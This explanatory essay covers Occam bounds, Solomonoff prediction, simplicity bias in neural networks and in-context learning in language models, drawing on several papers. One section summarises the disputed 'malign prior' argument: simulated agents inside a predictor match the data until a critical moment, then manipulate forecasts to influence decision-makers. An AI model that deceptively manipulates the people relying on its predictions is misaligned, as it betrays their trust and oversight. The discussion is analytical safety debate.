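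In response to a similar objection, Grünwald and Langford argue that people apply Bayesian methods to misspecified classes all the time, since they often don't know what produces the noise. The example also shows that a low log loss does not guarantee a low risk. A mixture's total log loss always stays close to that of its best component, but when every component is wrong about the noise, the mixture may still make considerably more mistakes than the best rule.

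### A shortcut that fits the training data

In the remaining case, the class contains a perfect rule and there is no noise, but the inputs change after training. In the eight-bit example, the label is the XOR of the second and fifth bits. During training, the seventh bit always equals the label, and the other bits are fair coin flips. Suppose the rule "copy bit 7" takes 10 bits to describe and the XOR rule takes 20.

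| | Copy bit 7 | XOR of bits 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
| Occam bound after 1,000 examples | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Risk on the training distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Risk once bit 7 is a coin flip | 50% | 0 |

The rule that copies bit 7 makes no errors as long as new inputs come from the training distribution, so even a very large held-out test set from that distribution would show none. Once bit 7 becomes random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the rule is wrong half the time. This does not contradict the Occam bound, which limits the risk only on the distribution that produced the sample.

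More training data would not have helped either. The two rules agree on every training input, so the copying rule always keeps 1,024 times the weight of the XOR rule. Something other than the data would have to favour XOR, such as a language in which it is shorter or the knowledge that bit 7 is unreliable. If the shortcut had been the longer rule, the same preference for short descriptions would have favoured XOR.

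Some changes in the inputs do much less harm. If no input becomes more than c times as probable as it was in training, no rule's risk can grow by more than a factor of c. For example, if no input became more than twice as probable, a rule with a risk of at most 1.4 per cent would have a risk of at most 2.8 per cent. No such limit applies to the change to bit 7, because half of the new inputs have a seventh bit that differs from the label, and these inputs had probability zero in training.

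A learner that stopped learning after training is now wrong half the time. If a learner keeps seeing labels and has only the two rules to consider, it discards the copying rule at the first input where they disagree, which takes two examples on average. With the full prior, it may also have to discard variants such as "copy bit 7 unless the first bit is 1". The weighted vote still makes at most 20 mistakes in total, counted from the start of training, because the XOR rule has length 20.

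Recovery can be slower if the shortcut also reproduces errors in the labels. Suppose one recorded label in ten is wrong, and bit 7 matches the recorded label in training, errors included. A version of the copying rule that allows for 1 per cent noise then gains about 450 bits on XOR over 1,000 examples. After the change it loses about 2.9 bits per label relative to XOR, so XOR on its own would need about 160 labels to catch up. A universal mixture also contains the program "copy bit 7 for 1,000 items, then use XOR". If that program is 35 bits longer than the plain copying program, it catches up about 12 labels after the change.

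A predictor for the joint string can also use patterns in the inputs as evidence. During training, bit 7 is the XOR of two other input bits, so a program that predicts the inputs well already contains the XOR calculation. It can label an input by reusing that code or by copying bit 7, and the two may differ in length by far less than 10 bits. When the pattern in the inputs breaks, the joint predictor can also detect the change before any new label arrives. But the unlabelled inputs don't determine whether the labels follow bit 7 or the XOR rule.

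### Programs that contain agents

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a stranger way that short programs can lead to bad predictions, and Mark Xu expanded on it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). When the inputs are as rich as films, a good program for the joint string might simulate a whole universe and read the data off some part of it. Some simulated universes could contain intelligent beings who work out that someone is using M to make decisions. These beings could make the part the program reads match the data until an important moment, then change it to influence whoever relies on the forecast. If such a program is shorter than the alternatives without this manipulation, M gives it more weight.

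The argument remains disputed. Cole Wyeth wrote in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that M does not account for the fact that whatever computes it is part of the world it predicts. He thinks this lends the argument some credence, though he has many reservations. A commenter on his post expected the attack to fail once someone tries to formalise it, and added that it may not apply to approximations that can actually be run. According to *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, the part about Solomonoff induction contributes little, and a more general argument can replace it. In a 2022 reply listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* (last edited in February 2026), Charlie Steiner accepts the conclusion but considers it "not a big deal". The limit of K(f) mistakes for a conditional predictor covers such programs too. But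 it counts all mistakes equally, however serious, and a program of this kind would make its mistake when it mattered most.

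## What trained neural networks show

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes to reduce errors on a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples, so they can represent an enormous number of rules that fit the training sample perfectly. Nearly all of these rules do badly on new inputs, yet trained networks often do well, so something must favour the good rules. One possibility, drawn from the debate over Occam's razor, is a bias towards simple rules. Networks are well suited to testing this idea because we can measure the bias and change its strength.

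### Which rules an untrained network computes

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues investigated this question using rules that label each of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Their fully connected network had ten layers of 40 units, with each unit receiving the outputs of all units in the previous layer. They set its parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The probability that random parameters produce the rule f is the network's prior probability P(f), which plays the same role as a program's weight in a universal mixture.

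To measure complexity, they wrote each rule as a string of 128 labels, with the inputs in a fixed order, and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The measure depends on the number of words in the dictionary that the compression algorithm builds from the string, as *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains. A string of 128 zeros needs very few words, and a typical string of coin flips needs many. If K̃(f) is the complexity of f on this measure, then roughly

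P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. Any particular complicated rule is therefore extremely improbable before training starts.

In networks of ReLU units, a common type, the strength of this bias barely depends on the spread of the random parameters, but in tanh networks the bias weakens as the spread increases. This let Mingard and colleagues change the bias without changing the architecture. They compared tanh networks whose parameters had a standard deviation of 1, which gives a strong bias, with tanh networks where it was 8, which gives a weaker one.

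### What a weaker bias does

The strongly biased and weakly biased networks were each trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training label right, then tested on the other 64. This was repeated from 1,000 random starting points for each target rule. The strongly biased network made far fewer test errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2^64 rules that fit the training labels, did no better than chance.

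The weakly biased network still has a large bias by ordinary standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest rules about 10^25 times the probability of an average rule. This isn't enough to outweigh the larger number of complex rules, because the number of rules with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each rule had probability proportional to 2^(−K), the 2^20 rules of complexity 20 would have the same total probability as the 2^100 rules of complexity 100. If the probability were instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), the total for the rules of complexity 100 would be about 10^12 times larger than for those of complexity 20.

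The measurements show the same contrast. For the strongly biased network, the total probability is nearly the same at every level of complexity. For the weakly biased network, most of the probability belongs to complex rules, and training does not overcome this. The weakly biased network typically learned a rule more complex than the target, while the strongly biased network most often learned one simpler than the target.

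Training seems to add little to the bias in the prior. To predict which rules the trained networks would find, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by an estimate of how likely rules at that level are to fit the sample. This reproduced the main trends for both networks. They also cite a bound that resembles the Occam bound. If P(S) is the probability that a network with random parameters fits all m training labels, then, ignoring smaller terms,

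test error ≤ ln(1/P(S)) / m

If random parameters fit 64 labels with probability 2^(−20), the bound is about 22 per cent. The 20 bits replace the description length of a single rule. They measure the combined prior probability of all the rules that fit, so many moderately improbable rules can together give as good a bound as one probable rule.

In another experiment, with 100 training examples, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned rule whose complexity exceeded a cap. The learners usually could not fit the training labels when the cap was below the target's complexity, and their test errors were lowest when the cap equaled it. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the cap, but the strongly biased network's error hardly changed.

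This adds to Sterkenburg's view that learning theory supports simple classes of rules rather than simple individual rules. The unbiased learner needed a simple class, but the strongly biased network did about as well with a class containing nearly every rule. A strong enough prior can therefore replace a restriction on the class. Someone still has to choose the prior, just as they would the class.

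### One bias among many

The study's title mentions Occam's razor, and Mingard and colleagues call Lempel-Ziv complexity a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since both priors include all hypotheses and favour the simple ones exponentially. Sterkenburg accepts that the measured bias is interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that treating it as a stand-in for a universal prior is useful or even meaningful. Every prior favours what is short in some code, and the bias of these networks happens to resemble one family of compression algorithms. In his view, the next step is to work out which kinds of data suit the bias and which do not.

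Lempel-Ziv complexity can be much higher than Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short pseudo-random number generator can produce 128 labels that look like coin flips. These labels have low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator is short, but Lempel-Ziv compression can barely shorten them because they contain hardly any repetition.

Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results. One measure in the 2018 paper counts the operations in a small logical formula for each rule, written as an OR of AND terms. The XOR of all seven bits needs 64 terms in this form, although a one-line program can compute it. So the alternative measures can also misjudge simple rules, and their agreement on most rules doesn't make any of them universal.

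Sterkenburg's objection seems right, but it does not undermine the main experimental result. Mingard and colleagues fixed a measure of complexity, weakened the networks' bias towards functions that are simple on that measure, and found that the networks generalised worse on simple targets. This is evidence that the bias matters, whatever we call it. To explain why networks succeed on real problems, we also need evidence that real labels are simple on a similar measure, and the compression results of Goldblum and colleagues provide some.

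A theoretical result in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (May 2026) seems to connect networks to Kolmogorov complexity more directly. The paper considers a common training method that adds a penalty for large parameters to the log loss. For a rule f, let C(f) be its log loss on the training data plus K(f), the total that the minimum description length principle minimises. The paper proves that, for the network that minimises the penalised loss, the ratio of C to its lowest possible value approaches 1 as tasks become more complex.

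This does not answer Sterkenburg either. The result requires the best possible parameters, which ordinary training may not find, and a penalty whose strength depends on the lowest value of C, which nobody can compute in general. It also concerns the ratio between the network's C and the lowest C, which can be close to 1 even when the difference is large. If the best rule has C = 1,000,000 and the network's rule has C = 1,010,000, the ratio is only 1.01, but the network's rule is 10,000 bits worse. In a universal mixture, a difference that large would reduce a rule's weight by a factor of 2^10,000. The theorem describes a limit, so we cannot infer that networks trained on a finite sample pick the rules that K favours.

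### When the simpler rule is wrong

The strongly biased network tends to find rules simpler than the target. Such a rule fits all 64 training labels but is wrong on some of the remaining inputs. If it is wrong on six of the 64 test inputs, its test error is about 9 per cent. But if later inputs come only from those six, it is wrong every time, as with the shortcut through bit 7.

The experiments on seven-bit inputs measure the first of these errors. Their training and test inputs come from the same source, so they show that the bias is useful under that condition when the target is simple. A different source could contain many more of the inputs on which the simple rule fails. A stronger bias towards simple rules could then make the network less accurate, even if the bias made it accurate before.

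### Many documents, each a sequence

Language models combine the two kinds of prediction problem. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Developers usually train it on a huge collection of documents and treat these as independent draws from one source. Within each document, however, tokens depend strongly on the ones before them.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) describe a two-step process for producing each training sequence. We first draw a task ν with probability w(ν), then draw the whole sequence from ν. A sufficiently flexible network trained to minimise its expected log loss on such sequences does best by imitating the mixture ξ of all tasks, weighted by w(ν). So learning from i.i.d. documents produces a Bayesian sequence predictor. After training, the parameters are fixed, and the network adapts to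 a new document only through the tokens it has already read, which is called in-context learning. If the document is a list of inputs and labels, in-context learning amounts to predicting labels on a joint string.

The weights in this mixture come from how common each task is in the training data, which need not be related to simplicity. If one document in 1,000 follows a labelling rule, that rule starts with a weight of 1/1,000, even if its shortest description takes a million bits. In a universal mixture, a 10-bit program has about the same weight. A simple rule that no training document follows has no weight. To imitate Solomonoff prediction, we would have to generate the training documents by running random programs.

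### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network to predict the outputs of random programs one symbol at a time. They generated the programs for a small universal machine with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in all.

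A network's predicted probabilities always add up to 1, so the natural target is M_norm rather than M. When a program's output was shorter than 256 symbols, Grau-Moya and colleagues counted the log loss only up to the end of the output, so the network did not learn to reserve probability for programs that stop. The limits on running time and program length make the target computable but no longer universal.

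No exact solution is available for this data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues computed an upper limit on an ideal predictor's loss as a rough benchmark. To do this, they removed redundant instructions from each generating program and used the shortened program's probability. All the networks had lower losses than this limit. This is possible even though they never saw the programs, because many programs can produce the same output and an ideal predictor adds up their weights. The result shows that the networks learned a lot about the data, but not that they came close to the ideal.

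A sharper test uses data from a variable-order Markov source, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the best mixture for such data exactly. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on this data, and the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory) both matched the algorithm's performance. Networks can thus learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture, at least for a class of sources far narrower than all programs.

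The third source consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote these as joint strings of alternating inputs and outputs, separated by special symbols. They trained the networks on the entire string but scored only the output symbols, because the inputs are usually random and the loss on them doesn't measure how well a network does the task. This is the same as predicting a joint string and counting only the label losses. The inputs come from simple random sources, so they don't raise the difficulties that arise with films.

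The networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than random guessing on the other two sources, which they had not seen in training. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, although the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff prediction. They suggest next changing the distribution over programs so that useful programs come up more often, and they prove that this can preserve universality.

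In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) fed random characters through LSTMs with random parameters, fed some of the outputs through new random LSTMs, and trained a Transformer on the resulting sequences. Without further training, the Transformer predicted six simple test sources better than chance (8 bits per character, for 256 possible characters). On some of them it also beat a Markov model fitted to the preceding text, and larger Transformers did better than small ones. With this pre-training, models also learned faster from real data and generalised better than without it.

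One of Bloem's test sources is close to a supervised learning problem. Each string contains 10 random bits followed by 20 bits computed from them by logical operations such as XOR. A perfect predictor has a loss of 10 bits on the random part and none on the rest, or about 0.32 bits per character counting the separator. On some of his test sources, Bloem's Transformer did not yet beat the Markov model, although he designed those sources so that a better solution exists.

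His theory also shows that each added round of random computation makes the class of possible sources at least as rich as before, but shrinks the guaranteed constant with which the new mixture dominates the old one by a fixed factor. After k rounds, the limit on the extra log loss has therefore grown by an amount proportional to k, just as it grows with a longer program.

### Why sampling short programs is slow

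Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, compared a fixed distribution over programs with a learned one. In the fixed distribution, a program's probability falls by a constant factor with each instruction, as in Solomonoff's prior. For the learned distribution, one network writes programs and a second learns to predict their outputs. Reinforcement learning shifts the first network towards programs whose outputs are useful for training the second. The method measures usefulness by how well the parameter change that a program's output would cause in the second network aligns with that network's recent progress.

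Both versions use the same universal machine, so both can in principle produce any computable pattern. But when Cowsik and colleagues tested the predicting networks on natural data such as text, images and music, those trained on the fixed distribution improved much more slowly with additional computing power than those trained on the learned version. They also showed little in-context learning, while the networks trained on the learned version reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on tasks such as reversing a string once they had seen enough examples in context.

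Progress is slow because the fixed distribution rarely produces programs for some simple sequences. One program for the Fibonacci sequence has ten instructions and an end marker. With 19 symbols to choose from at each place, the fixed distribution produces it about once in 10^14 draws, which corresponds to a description of about 47 bits. An exact mixture with these weights would therefore lose at most about 47 bits on the Fibonacci sequence, however long it gets, but the program will almost never appear in the samples a network learns from. In 164 million draws from the fixed distribution, Cowsik and colleagues found programs for arithmetic sequences but none for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The learned distribution produced programs for all four within 512 rounds of training.

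A program with weight 2^(−47) can still contribute to a mixture over all programs, but sampling at that rate would almost never produce it. This supports Sterkenburg's complaint that advice to approximate Solomonoff prediction gives little practical guidance. The fixed distribution follows the definition more closely, but the learned one, which favours particular programs, works better.

No training distribution was best for every kind of data. Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on strings from random grammars, which contain nested phrases much as sentences do. These networks did better than the self-play networks on text and code, but much worse on images, music, audio and speech. A prior designed for one kind of data can hurt performance on another.

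These experiments used networks much smaller than current language models, with fewer than 25 million parameters. The training sequences contained no natural data, but natural data still had some influence because Cowsik and colleagues used results on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They chose settings for the fixed distribution the same way, so this doesn't explain the difference between the two.

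### Rare tasks and shifted tasks

A trained network only approximates the best mixture, and Li and Teng work out what this can cost. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of the exact mixture ξ, with tasks drawn as in training. For a task with weight w, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about

1.1 × ( log(1/w) + η/w )

where the squares include both possible symbols at each position. The first term is like the usual cost of learning the task. The second comes from the approximation and can be far larger. With η = 0.01 bits, the limits are:

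| Share of training sequences | Exact mixture | Approximate mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 7 | about 22 |
| 1 in a million | about 14 | about 11,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 21 | about 11 million |

Li and Teng prove that no better argument could remove the η/w term. Their proof uses a prefix that is very rare in training but certain to occur in one particular task. Suppose the exact mixture gives this prefix a probability of one in a million, and we change the mixture's forecasts to one half for the 10,000 symbols after it. The change adds at most 1 bit of loss per symbol when the prefix occurs, so it adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected training loss. But in the task where the prefix always occurs, all 10,000 of these forecasts are useless.

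If we instead average over tasks with the same frequencies as in training, the extra error is at most a constant times η. This may explain why a network can do well on broad tests and still fail badly on unusual tasks. But this is a worst-case result, so a real network may do much better on rare tasks than the table shows, for instance if those tasks share structure with common ones.

The theorem also covers a change in the mix of tasks after training. If no task becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the error bound is of the order of

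log C + C × η

With η = 0.01, this expression is about 3.4 for C = 10 and about 10,000 for C = one million. The condition is similar to the limit on how much more probable any single input may become under distribution shift. Neither guarantee holds if something that never occurred in training starts to occur. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add artificial examples of rare but important tasks to the training data, since a larger weight w reduces η/w.

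Grau-Moya and colleagues included a shift of this kind in their experiments by training networks on sequences of 256 symbols and testing them on sequences of 1,024. Symbols beyond position 256 never contributed to the training loss, so two networks with the same training loss could behave completely differently there. Transformers failed on the longer sequences from both the Markov sources and the algorithmic tasks, even though the largest ones were the best or among the best at the training length. LSTMs coped best with the extra length on the Markov sources, so networks trained on the same data behaved differently outside the training range depending on their architecture.

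### Does the order of examples matter?

If a language model receives labelled examples that are independent draws, their order should not affect its forecasts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this requirement called the martingale property. For items z₁ to zₙ that the model has already seen, it requires

probability that item n + 1 is z = probability that item n + k is z

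for every z and every k. Exchangeable data must satisfy this equation, because all the unseen items are interchangeable.

Their example is a medical trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. We can ask a model directly for the probability that patient 51 recovers. We can also let the model invent results for patients 51 to 99, add these to its context, and then ask about patient 100. Averaged over many sets of invented results, this answer should equal the direct one, because invented results contain no new information about the drug. If the direct answer is 70 per cent and the average is 80 per cent, the model does not treat the patients as exchangeable.

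Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments on artificial data from simple, known sources. The martingale property held when the models generated only a few items, but over longer runs their forecasts drifted, which violates the property. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian statistician's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian and warn against using these models to fill in missing data in settings such as medical trials.

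The warning is reasonable, but the conclusion is too broad for sequence prediction in general, because a Bayesian mixture that includes order-dependent sources can also violate the equation. For example, after seeing 010101, such a mixture may be nearly certain that the next symbol is 0 and the one after it is 1. M is a coherent predictor and behaves this way. The drift therefore shows only that the models do not act as Bayesians who assume exchangeable data.

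A language model may even be sensible not to assume this, because many lists in ordinary documents, such as rankings and diaries, have a meaningful order, and nothing guarantees that the examples it is given are independent draws. Someone who knows that the examples are independent can make the result depend less on their order by shuffling them several times and averaging the forecasts. The four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the drift may be quite different in size in current models.

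### Compressing a single puzzle

The sequence-predicting networks described above all learned from large collections of other sequences before testing. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) presents CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it has to solve. Each ARC-AGI puzzle demonstrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, sometimes only two pairs, and the solver has to produce the output grid for a new input. CompressARC follows the minimum description length principle: it searches for a short description of the puzzle and uses that description to infer the missing output.

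Two related systems show more clearly how compression can reveal a rule, because they search for explicit models of the grids instead of training a network. *MADIL* (2025) starts with a plain code that treats the examples as independent and assumes no connection between inputs and outputs. Each cell has one of ten colours and takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so a 10 × 10 grid takes about 332 bits plus a few for its size. The system then accepts a more complicated model only if it saves more bits in encoding the examples than the extra bits needed to describe the model.

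*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives the numbers for one puzzle, with every example counted ten times so that a handful of examples can outweigh the length of a model:

| | Inputs | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 10,654 bits | 1,723 bits | 12,377 bits |
| Solution | 1,785 bits | 54 bits | 1,839 bits |

In the solution, the part of the model that describes the outputs is 54 bits long. The output grids take no additional bits, because the model computes them from its description of the inputs. Similarly, if a labelling rule fits without errors, the labels in a joint string take no bits beyond those needed for the rule.

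About 84 per cent of the total saving comes from the inputs. This helps if the rule moves or recolours the same objects that make the inputs compressible, as in the two-cluster example. If the inputs had an elaborate but irrelevant background, most of the saving would come from describing that background, and a search guided by total length could mostly improve that description. The designers of ARC puzzles mostly choose inputs to illustrate a rule, so a description of the inputs is more likely to be useful than it would be for films.

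CompressARC uses no training data, yet it solves what its paper calls "a surprisingly large portion" of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. The leading systems at the time were language models trained on specially extended and curated data sets.

CompressARC has built-in assumptions, however. Its paper describes the architecture as heavily engineered, with many custom operations. These operations determine which patterns have short descriptions, just as the choice of universal machine does for M. Two or three examples per puzzle are too few to make up for a poor choice of operations, so much of CompressARC's success probably depends on how well its designers' choices suit the puzzles.
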